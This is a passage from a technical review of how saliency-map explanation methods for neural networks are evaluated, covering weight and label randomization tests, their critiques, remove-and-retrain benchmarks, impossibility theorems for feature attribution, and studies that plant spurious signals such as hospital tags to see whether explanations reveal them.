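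Plain gradient maps and their SmoothGrad versions changed substantially. Grad-CAM maps broke up into disconnected patches. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but for a handwritten 0 they still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input maps changed mainly in the signs of their scores and kept the shape of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could plausibly mistake these maps for legitimate ones.

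Adebayo and colleagues explain the purpose of the label test with a medical case. If someone trained a model on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses and the explanations stayed the same, then the explanations did not depend on how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis. One reviewer was not fully convinced, because the features that help a network memorise an image might also help it classify the image, so even an accurate map could stay the same. Randomizing the weights doesn't raise this problem, since a random network has neither memorised nor learned anything. The evidence from shuffled labels is also narrower, because it comes only from small pictures with large blank areas.

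### Multiplying by the input

Gradient times input contains the input as a factor, and integrated gradients contains the difference between the input and the baseline. That factor stays the same no matter what happens to the weights. Take a picture of ten pixels, six black (0) and four white (1), and multiply it by two gradients that have nothing to do with each other:

| Pixel | Input | Gradient A | Gradient B | Map A | Map B |
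|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 0 | any numbers | any numbers | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | −2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| 10 | 1 | −4 | −3 | −4 | −3 |

With signs, the rank correlation between map A and map B is 0.02. Without signs it is 0.92, although the sizes of the scores on the four white pixels are uncorrelated. The correlation is high because the six black pixels tie for last place in both maps. Even if the white pixels' scores had been in exactly opposite orders of size, the correlation without signs would be 0.85.

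In the workshop paper, the unsigned correlation between the integrated gradients of trained and random networks was close to 1 on MNIST, where nearly 80 percent of the pixels in a typical image are black. When Sundararajan and Taly repeated the comparison on 50 digits using only the pixels that were not black, the correlation fell to about 0.4. They got almost the same figure, 0.424, by multiplying the digits by random vectors. Pen strokes vary in brightness, and brighter pixels tend to get larger scores whatever the gradient is. With the signs included, the correlation over all pixels fell to zero.

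Sundararajan and Taly also found that the pictures discard the total of the scores. For integrated gradients, this total equals the change in output from the baseline, and it approached zero as the network became random and its score for the original class dropped. Both the workshop paper and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* stretched every map to the same range before displaying it, so a map whose scores summed to almost zero looked as strong as any other. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledged the loss but argued that it would not change how people perceive the pictures. That seems right, but it supports changing the display as much as it supports distrusting the method.

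Photographs contain few fully black pixels, so shared zeros cannot be the whole explanation for them. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied ImageNet photographs by pairs of random vectors and found that the photograph still dominated the product. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues later tested this explanation in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021) by leaving out the input factor. Without it, the integrated gradients of an Inception network looked random from the third randomized layer onward, and their SSIM with the original was about half as high as with it. However, the scores no longer add up to the change in output when the factor is left out.

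A linear model shows the same effect without an experiment. If f(x) = w·x and the weights w are random, the plain gradient is w, which looks like white noise. Integrated gradients gives (x − x′) × w, where x′ is the baseline, and this product looks like a noisy copy of the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues write it as (x − x′) × w/2, but the factor of one half is a mistake, which doesn't affect their experiments. For f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 0x₂ at (2, 5), with a baseline of zero, the scores should add up to 6, the rise in the output, but their formula gives 3 and 0.

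### How guided backpropagation redraws the photograph

Guided backpropagation does not multiply by the input, so it must preserve the picture in some other way. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* gives a proof for a simple network with one layer of random filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network applies to every patch of the image. For a patch y and filters w₁, w₂ and so on, filter i responds only if wᵢ·y is positive, and the backward signal passes only through the filters that responded.

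All of these filters point at least slightly in the direction of the patch, y. In every other direction, their weights are as likely to be negative as positive. Averaging over many filters therefore cancels the other directions and leaves a result proportional to y.

The plain gradient prevents this by multiplying each filter by Vᵢ, a weight from the layer above. In a random network Vᵢ is negative half the time, so the filters cancel each other and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative signals, so the common part survives:

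Σ max(Vᵢ, 0) × wᵢ ≈ constant × y

where the sum runs over the filters that responded to the patch. Repeating this for all the patches reproduces the whole photograph, whichever class the map supposedly explains.

The averaging works well because filters are small, so a moderate number of them can reconstruct a patch. A random network in which every unit takes the entire image as input reproduced a picture less well with 70,000 units than a random convolutional network did with 64 filters. Trained filters don't respond to some patches, such as plain background, so the map shows mainly the object and looks more like an explanation. But in a trained network called VGG-16, the map looked nearly the same when the final layers, which turn the detected patterns into a class, were given random weights.

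### One filter as an edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues offer a related explanation for why so many maps look like line drawings. They consider a network with a single filter, which applies the filter everywhere, turns negative responses into zero and adds up the rest. If w_kl are the filter's weights and a is 1 wherever the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere, the gradient at pixel (i, j) is

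∂f/∂x_ij = Σ a_(i+k, j+l) × w_kl

with k and l running over −1, 0 and 1. The brightness of the pixel does not appear in the formula. The gradient depends only on which of the nine responses around the pixel are positive.

A single row of pixels shows the consequence. The row below goes from dark (1) to bright (4), and these values continue past its two ends. The filter has three arbitrary weights, (2, −3, 2).

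| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Filter's response | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | −2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Response positive? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The fifth response, for example, is 2 × 1 − 3 × 4 + 2 × 4 = −2. The gradient is 1 throughout the dark and bright regions and changes only around the border between them. With the weights (−2, 5, −2), the gradients become 1, 1, 3, −4, 3, 1, 1 and 1. The numbers have changed, but the border still stands out in the same place. A filter with only positive weights would not show the border, because it responds positively everywhere and gives a flat gradient, but most random filters have weights of both signs.

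The plain gradient highlights edges in this small network, yet it passes the test in large ones. This is probably because the small network adds up its responses, so they all count positively and cannot cancel. In a larger random network, later layers multiply the responses by weights of both signs, which scrambles the gradient map. Guided backpropagation removes the negative signals and so restores the conditions of the small network.

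Adebayo and colleagues say only that "perhaps a similar principle applies" to stacked layers. A reviewer also objected that a network with one filter is a kind of edge detector, so a map full of edges describes it correctly.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector. For photographs of a junco, an ear of corn and a terrier, the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM came closest to that output. When they blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges, these two methods produced much the same maps as before. Because objects have edges, a viewer who knows that the picture shows a bird sees the bird's outline in the map and may conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape.

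A saliency map's resemblance to an edge detector's output would be weak evidence against the method on its own, since networks do use edges and an accurate map might well show them. Randomization is better evidence, because edges still appear in the map when the network no longer uses them.

An untrained network still preserves much of the structure in an image, however, because it combines neighbouring pixels and treats every part of the image alike. The workshop paper cites Alain and Bengio, who trained a classifier on the activations of a network with random weights and misread only about 2 percent of MNIST digits. This result is as much a warning about probes as about saliency maps, because it shows that a probe can be accurate even when the network has learned nothing.

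### What an invariance rules out

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* argues that an explanation method cannot serve a task if it is invariant to something the task depends on, meaning that its output stays the same when that aspect of the model or data changes. Let E(f, x) be the map that a method produces for network f and image x. Suppose f is sound and another network g is defective, but E(f, x) = E(g, x) for every image. Anyone who judges the networks by their maps must then reach the same verdict on both, and will be wrong about one of them. Sharper pictures, more examples or a more careful viewer would not help, because the two sets of maps are identical.

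Whether an invariance is harmful depends on the task. A method that ignores a network's weights is useless for debugging, but finding the main object in a photograph may not depend much on the weights. Mahendran and Vedaldi had found that their pictures revealed little about individual neurons, yet they used the same pictures as a starting point for separating objects from their backgrounds and came close to the best results of the time. Guided backpropagation's invariance is acceptable for this use, as long as nobody presents the result as an explanation of the network's answer.

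The argument holds strictly only when the maps are identical. For integrated gradients, a computer that reads the signed scores can easily distinguish a trained network from a random one, while a person who sees only the scores' magnitudes may not be able to. Whether the method passes therefore depends partly on how people display the scores. Adebayo and colleagues relied on numerical measures and their own inspection of the maps, and did not test whether other viewers could tell the maps apart.

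Passing the tests proves much less than failing them. A tool that seeded a random number generator with a network's weights and drew the resulting noise would produce a different map for every network and pass both tests while explaining nothing. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, 2023) found that random noise does score highly on cascading randomization, one of several objections later researchers raised. Adebayo and colleagues presented the tests as a minimum requirement to check before using a method. The plain gradient passed, which shows that its maps depend in some way on the weights and the labels, but not that the brightest pixels are the ones the network relied on.

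## The tests are themselves tested, 2018 to 2025

By 2019, researchers were citing the randomization tests to promote their own saliency methods. Gupta and Arora (2019) put the result in their title, *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*. Their method starts from gradient times input, whose maps had kept the outline of a bird after Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network. It computes a map for every class and compares the scores at each pixel. The chosen class keeps a positive score only if no other class has a higher one there, and a negative score only if no other class has a lower one. For example, a pixel that scores 4 for the digit "3" and 6 for the digit "7" is blank in the map for "3".

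In a random network, every class is equally likely to have the highest score at a pixel. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the chosen class would have the highest score at about one pixel in a thousand and the lowest at about as many. The map becomes almost empty, so the bird disappears and the method passes the test. The competition rule alone causes this, so it would happen even if the original map were poor. Gupta and Arora argue that competition does less damage in a trained network, where the chosen class often scores two to four times as high as the others. But they compared the trained maps only by eye and did not check whether the remaining pixels mattered more to the network than the blanked ones.

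Other papers made the test a routine step. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that its maps pass, *SUNY* (2023) shows a passing result for one example photograph, and *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) ran the test on 1,000 photographs. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method in the comparison passed, so the test did not help to choose among them.

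Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, designed a vision transformer, a network that processes a photograph as a set of patches, so that the patches' contributions add up to the class score. After they randomized its layers, the correlation between the new maps and the originals fell below 0.5. They wrote that this suggests the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test cannot support that conclusion, because a map of pure noise would have correlated even less. Their better evidence came from restoring patches to a blank image, starting with those the map ranked highest. On ImageNet, the predicted class's probability averaged 0.57 during this process with their maps and 0.49 with Grad-CAM's.

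### The measure, the task and the network

Sundararajan and Taly showed that integrated gradients passes the test if the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. They concluded only that the workshop paper had not shown the method to be untrustworthy, not that the method was trustworthy. The best reply is that people look at pictures, and a picture without signs can still mislead them. Both points hold, and researchers still have to choose whether to keep the signs. *Playing the network backward* (2026), for example, drops them because their meaning may differ between the trained and the random network.

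The choice of similarity measure can also reverse the result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compares a vision transformer's maps before and after randomizing all its weights. Their cosine similarity was 0.963, which looks like a clear failure, but their rank correlation was −0.163, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 11 percent, about what chance would produce. The rank correlation is the better guide here because smooth maps tend to have a high cosine similarity wherever their bright spots lie.

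Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task had distorted the original results. An MNIST image contains a digit on a black background and nothing else. A correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map for a random network might reasonably do so too. The two maps would then look alike even if the saliency method worked perfectly. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average the change over the tasks t that an image x might belong to:

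Λ(x) = Σ [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] × Pr(t | x)

where S is the saliency map, M_t is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network.

They then built tasks for which they knew the right answer. In one, a network had to tell whether a digit's bottom half was missing. In another, images contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to name the added shape. They also placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a particular group of five classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso in the trained network and both pictures in the random one. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed the test and produced the right map.

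This is good evidence that guided backpropagation's output sometimes depends on the network. It is weaker evidence that the method is safe to use, because Yona and Greenfeld judged a few examples by eye, and a user with an ordinary photograph classifier still faces the original failure. Both results can be true, because guided backpropagation may show which parts of the image a network's trained filters respond to while revealing little about how the network turns those responses into a particular class. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should debug a network with a method that is independent of it, but they doubt that the test, done carefully, is strict enough to tell existing methods apart.

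Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that the result also differs between images and text. They trained a BERT language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative. After randomization, its integrated gradients became dissimilar to the originals, even with the input factor that preserves the outline of a photograph. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and the researchers added up the scores along that list, so positive and negative scores could cancel. However, they measured similarity with SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. When they used signed rank correlation for both, the correlation fell to about zero in both cases. Much of the contrast therefore comes from whether the similarity measure responds to visual outlines.

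Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, extended the tests to object detectors, which are networks that draw boxes around objects and name them. They scored four saliency methods on three detectors, using six visual criteria and 15 images. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On the third detector, Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation scored 1 and integrated gradients scored 5. The researchers concluded that the result depends more on the detector than on the method, and called EfficientDet-D0 the most interpretable.

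The paper's own explanation weakens part of this conclusion. EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation has nothing to modify and becomes the plain gradient. Its pass on that detector is therefore a pass for the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, randomizing the weights produced a checkerboard pattern, and SSIM stayed high because the pattern resembled itself even after it moved. The paper also reports in one place that every method passed and in another that Faster R-CNN failed. Such inconsistencies are easy to introduce when nobody has set a threshold for how much a map must change.

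### Why noise gets the best score

Binder and colleagues began by showing that two kinds of test can rank saliency methods differently. Using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, they blurred the 30 regions that each map ranked highest, one after another, and tracked the probability of the class. The better the map, the faster the probability should fall. Guided backpropagation did substantially better on this test than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, but worse than all three on the randomization test.

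Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) showed the same conflict. LRP starts with the class score and divides it backward through the network. In a simple version, each unit divides its share among the units below in proportion to their contributions to it. If a unit has a share of 8 and the two units below it contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2.

Part of the explanation lies in SSIM. For matching patches A and B of two maps, it is

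SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

Here μ is a patch's average score, σ² is its variance, σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Covariance is positive when pixels that score high in one patch tend to score high in the other, and zero when the patches are unrelated. If the covariance cannot be negative, the product is smallest when the covariance is zero.

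Suppose both patches have the same average and a variance of 1, and C₂ is 0.01, so the first factor is 1. If a method's maps keep a covariance of 0.4 after randomization, the SSIM is 0.81/2.01, or about 0.40. For a method that draws unrelated noise each time, it is 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. Because lower similarity counts as better, the noise method scores better. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and squared error.

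Adebayo and colleagues had taken the near-zero similarity between saliency maps and noise as a sign that their measures worked, and they do measure similarity well. But when researchers treat low similarity as a mark of quality, they combine the effect of the random weights and the noisiness of the method in one score. In deep ReLU networks the plain gradient behaves much like noise, which partly explains its excellent score.

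### What a faithful map should keep

The randomization itself also leaves much of the network alone. Until the last step of the cascade, some lower layers keep their trained weights. Binder and colleagues write the network as

f(x) = g(φ(x), θ)

where φ stands for the trained lower layers, g for the upper layers and θ for the upper layers' random weights. If φ does not respond to a pixel, the output cannot depend on it, whatever g does.

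A two-layer version of the model f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 0x₂ shows this. The lower layer computes h = 3x₁ + 0x₂, and the upper layer multiplies h by 1. Replacing the upper weight with −0.7 changes the gradient from (3, 0) to (−2.1, 0). An accurate map must still leave x₂ dark, and if it ignores signs, it ranks the two inputs as before. In a larger experiment, the researchers kept VGG-16 intact up to layer 12 and randomized everything above it. The LRP maps still showed lakes and grass as irrelevant, and a golf ball, a flagstick and the outline of a fish remained visible.

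Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose random weights from a bell curve centred on zero add up two groups of activations, n_L large ones and n_S small ones, and every large activation is at least K times any small one. If the large group's total is positive, the chance that the small group's total exceeds it is at most

½ − (1/π) arctan(K√(n_L/n_S))

For groups of equal size and K = 5, this is about 6 percent. The regions that most strongly activate the lower layers will therefore usually dominate the map both before and after randomization.

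Skip connections preserve still more, because they copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output. The network then behaves roughly like A(x, θ) + B(x), where only A contains the random weights. Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, a network with many such connections. Its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores, so a completely changed map would have misrepresented the network. The LRP map barely changed. The part of it that came through the layer's weights changed a great deal, but the part that came through the skip connection was larger and stayed the same.

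These arguments are strongest when the researcher has randomized only some layers. Neither they nor the occlusion result justifies dismissing guided backpropagation's failure on the bone X-ray network, where every weight was random. Blurring an object lowers the class score, so a method can do well on the occlusion test just by finding the object. The comparison did not include an edge detector, which would have shown how well a method could score that way.

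Binder and colleagues suggest repairing the test by measuring change only at pixels the remaining trained layers respond to, and by excluding whatever passes through skip connections. They concede that these repairs are hard to define formally or must be adapted to each architecture, so the test would no longer be universal. *Playing the network backward* makes a simpler revision, still running the cascade but leaving out SSIM, and cites their work as the reason. It also found that LIME and a version of SHAP gave completely flat maps on a fully random ResNet-50, because the output no longer depended on which patches were present.

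### Removing pixels and retraining

Part of the fall in an occlusion test may come from the unfamiliar look of the altered images. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be. A ResNet-50 network classified about 76.68 percent of ImageNet images correctly. Replacing a random 90 percent of each image's pixels with the average colour cut accuracy to 0.5 percent, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.53 percent. Most of the collapse therefore came from the images' unfamiliar appearance, and the remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information.

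Their test, called remove and retrain (ROAR), uses this approach to judge saliency maps:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure their accuracy on altered test images. The further it falls, the more information the removed pixels held.

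Hooker and colleagues first tried the procedure on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information. They ranked the useless inputs highest, then removed inputs in that order. Accuracy fell quickly when they didn't retrain the model, which made this worst possible ranking look good. When they did retrain it, accuracy stayed level until they had removed all 12 useless inputs.

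"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" (2019) compared each method with a random ranking and an edge detector on three collections of photographs. The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than the random ranking. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from several noisy copies of an image, did worse than a single map, although it takes more computation. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than the random ranking. One squares the maps before averaging them, and the other measures how much they vary.

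The tests disagree about the three basic methods:

| Method | Randomizing the weights | Blurring the top regions | Removing and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Passes | Weak | No better than random |
| Guided backpropagation | Fails | Strong | No better than random |
| Integrated gradients | Depends on signs | Weak | No better than random |

Retraining does not settle the disagreement, because the new networks may use pixels that the original ignored. If a network recognises a bird by its beak and someone removes the beak, a new network can learn to use the feathers. Accuracy may then hardly fall, even though the map correctly marked the beak as important to the original network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They argue, reasonably, that if accuracy falls a lot, the removed pixels were still very likely informative to the original network, but we can infer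 much less from a small fall.

ROAR also became a popular benchmark, but *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that it too is biased, persistently favouring blurry maps. This bias may have helped Grad-CAM, which produces coarse heatmaps, rank among the best methods in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019). That comparison needed 120 training runs (eight methods, five levels of removal and three repetitions), so the researchers used a collection of small images instead of ImageNet.

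### Questions a map cannot answer

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues asked in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) whether a user can tell from a saliency map how a model's output would change if one input changed slightly. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether a higher credit score would help, and a hospital might want to know whether a network responds to a watermark on an X-ray.

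Their main theorem covers methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output. Linearity means that if the model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

A model f with one input shows the difficulty. If the input is 2 and the baseline is 0, completeness requires the input's score to equal f(2) − f(0).

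| Model | f(0) | f(2) | Score | Effect of raising x slightly above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = \|x − 1\| − 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Output rises |
| f(x) = 1 − \|x − 1\| | 0 | 0 | 0 | Output falls |
| f(x) = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No change |

All three models get a score of zero, so nobody can tell them apart by their scores. The plain gradient can, because it is 1, −1 and 0. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any score and any behaviour near the input, a moderately flexible class of models contains one with both. The score therefore cannot identify the behaviour. If a user tries to detect some behaviour from the score alone, then in the worst case

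recall ≤ false positive rate

which is no better than tossing a coin.

The worst case might be rare among networks trained in practice, so the researchers also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. They trained ten networks for each and found the right answers by changing one input at a time and recording the output. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images all the methods did about as well as guessing. In the image experiments, the researchers tested the methods on single pixels, which is a harsher test than whether a network relied on a watermark or a face. But the theorem also extends to groups of inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and shows that scoring inputs in groups can avoid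 it.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then testing the network directly. For example, someone can check whether a watermark matters by altering it many times and seeing whether the output changes. This takes more computation than a gradient and answers only one question, but the answer does not depend on interpreting a saliency map.

### Rejecting without ranking

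None of these critics disputes that an explanation of a network should depend on the network. Binder and colleagues accept the randomization test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomizing the weights changes the map, but object to ranking the methods that pass by how similar their maps are before and after randomization. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* both treat the test as necessary but not sufficient. Adebayo and colleagues had called their work a stepping stone "rather than a verdict on existing methods". They also noted that people can deliberately manipulate saliency maps.

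A failure can still justify rejecting a method for a particular purpose, such as checking whether a network has learned its task. Good occlusion scores do not change this, because they cannot help a user tell apart two networks that produce the same map. But the espresso and baboon experiment shows that the rejection may not carry over to other uses or other kinds of network.

Passing these tests does not prove that a saliency method works, since noise, an almost blank map and integrated gradients with the signs kept can all pass. Evidence that a map is right has to come from cases where the answer is known, such as the text classifiers limited to ten words on which Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME.

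## Could explanations reveal an unsuspected defect? 2020 to 2022

A saliency map can depend on the network and still not help anyone notice that the network is faulty. To test whether maps help, researchers began deliberately building faulty networks, so they knew in advance what a good explanation should reveal.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs using pictures that put every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds, and it classified 97 percent of scenes without any animal as "bird" or "dog" by the scenery alone. Saliency maps highlighted the background, but they did not help detect wrong labels in the training data. The map for a mislabeled picture looked much like the map from a network that had learned the right label, with a structural similarity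 (SSIM) between 0.73 and 0.99.

The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers, and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier. The median ratings were 3 or 4 for a sound classifier and 2 or 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. The testers rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels more firmly, but the maps had little influence; they reacted mainly to the wrong breed names shown beside the pictures.

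In this experiment, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment with wolves and snow, the researchers knew about the background before they looked at any map. An auditor often doesn't know what to look for.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder case in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagined an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a tag the hospital prints on its X-rays. Such a tag is a spurious signal, meaning it predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. They planted a defect in a network, confirmed that the network had it, and checked whether an explanation revealed it. AuditBench applied the same design to language models in 2026.

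Each network estimated a child's age group from a hand X-ray, graded arthritis from a knee X-ray, or named a dog's breed. The researchers added a signal to the training images of a single class: a small hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. In one version of the hand task, only the X-rays of children before puberty had the tag. People can easily see the tag and the stripes but may overlook the blur.

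A network trained on such images might still ignore the signal, so the researchers measured its reliance with a spurious score. If j is the class that had the signal in training, the score is

score = P(network answers j for x with the signal, given that it does not answer j for x without it)

Suppose a network places 200 untagged X-rays in age groups other than "before puberty". If adding the tag moves 180 of them to "before puberty", the network's score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

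They then compared saliency maps in three ways, again using SSIM:

- **Known signal.** They compared the spurious network's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern.** They compared the two networks' maps of an ordinary image without the signal. This represents a user who has no idea what the signal is. A high value is bad, because the faulty network looks like the sound one.
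- **False alarm.** They compared the two networks' maps of an image containing the signal. A high value is again bad, because a user might accuse the sound network too.

On the researchers' scale, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The table gives the lowest and highest averages across the three tasks. The first column of each pair covers the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients.

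| Measure | Tag, three gradient methods | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, three gradient methods | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.47 to 0.79 | 0.76 to 0.88 | 0.13 to 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.35 |
| Cause for concern | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.64 to 0.75 | 0.22 to 0.38 | 0.64 to 0.71 |
| False alarm | 0.45 to 0.68 | 0.68 to 0.73 | 0.33 to 0.56 | 0.51 to 0.73 |

All four methods highlighted the tag to some degree when it was in the picture. Guided backpropagation did best, although it had failed the randomization test. None of the methods worked well for the blur, even when the researchers knew where it was.

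Highlighting the tag is useful only if maps of a sound network don't highlight it as well. Adebayo and colleagues therefore also compared the sound network's maps of tagged images with the ideal map for the faulty one. For dog breeds, the sound network's plain gradient maps scored 0.76, while the faulty network's scored 0.71. By this measure, the network that ignored the tag appeared to rely on it slightly more. This may be because a map highlighting only a tag is blank nearly everywhere, so any map with large dark areas resembles it. For the hand X-rays, the faulty network's maps scored higher, as they should, but the scores were only 0.65 and 0.56.

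The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning of an unknown tag, yet the similarity values for the three gradient methods are low, which means the two networks' maps of ordinary images differed. But networks can produce different maps when nothing is wrong with either. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, trained two networks of the same design on the same chest X-rays. The average similarity of the two networks' SmoothGrad maps was 0.18 for one collection of X-rays and 0.27 for another, and the values for the plain gradient and integrated gradients were also below 0.5. The low values in the table may therefore have little to do with the tag. In any case, an auditor usually has no sound copy of the network for comparison.

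### Concept activation vectors

A probe-like tool was also part of the study. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, had proposed describing networks with concepts people use, such as stripes, in place of pixels. Their method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), works as follows for the question of whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score:

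1. Collect pictures that show stripes and a set of random pictures. For some concepts, 30 pictures were enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. Its weights supply a direction v, which points from "random" toward "striped".
4. For each zebra picture x, calculate how the zebra score h would change if the activations f(x) moved slightly in that direction: S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v
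5. Calculate the TCAV score, the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive.
6. Repeat the process with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep the result only if the scores differ consistently from 0.5.

The first three steps produce a linear probe. The next two go beyond an ordinary probe because they concern the network's answer as well as what its activations contain. Suppose a layer has two activations and the classifier's weights are (2, −1), as in the toy probe for harmful requests. If the gradients of the zebra score for four pictures are (1, 0.5), (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0.5, 2), their dot products with the weights are 1.5, 3, 1 and −1. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Kim and colleagues first scale the weight vector v to length 1, which doesn't affect the signs.

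The last step is necessary because a linear classifier will find some direction even between two sets of random pictures. In one layer of a network, the test removed a high score for the concept "dotted" in zebras. The test is an early relative of the randomization tests, although it randomizes the examples rather than the network. It checks only whether the scores are consistent. If scores varied by about 0.1 from run to run, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs would be statistically significant but mean very little. Because the TCAV score counts only signs, a tiny positive effect adds as much to it as a large one.

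Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks for which they could establish roughly the right answer. They wrote captions such as "cab" into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with captions that were wrong at different rates. They then measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to find out whether it relied on the picture or the caption. The networks recognised cabs mostly from the picture, but some relied on the caption for cucumbers. The TCAV scores closely followed this pattern.

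The researchers also showed saliency maps of these networks to 50 people recruited online and asked how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Participants correctly judged which mattered more only 52 percent of the time, where chance was 50 percent. They were about as likely to feel very confident when wrong as when right. This is strong evidence against reading such maps by eye. The comparison with TCAV is biased in TCAV's favour, however, because the researchers did not ask participants to interpret TCAV scores.

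Kim and colleagues examined a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 and often rated mild disease as moderate. TCAV gave a fairly high score at the mild level to a type of aneurysm more typical of the moderate level, and the doctor they consulted wanted to tell the network to give these aneurysms less weight. TCAV gave a plausible reason for an error the researchers already knew about, and it could do so because someone had thought to test aneurysms.

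The 2022 study shows that TCAV's results depend heavily on which concepts the user chooses to test. Adebayo and colleagues gave TCAV the tag and the stripes as concepts, along with the finger joints, wrist and forearm bones that a radiologist would examine. It detected reliance on the tag and the stripes, but not on the blur. When they tested only the anatomical concepts, they found no significant difference between the faulty network and the sound one, so a user who ran only those tests would have had no reason to suspect the tag.

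Using software to propose concepts automatically did not solve the problem. One such method cuts images into segments and treats each as a candidate concept. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the images tested and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

A third kind of explanation ranks the training images by how much they influenced the network's answer to a new image. For a tagged X-ray, the most influential training images also tended to be tagged. This is a useful clue, but the user has to choose a tagged X-ray and notice what the influential images have in common.

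### Two hundred people judge the networks

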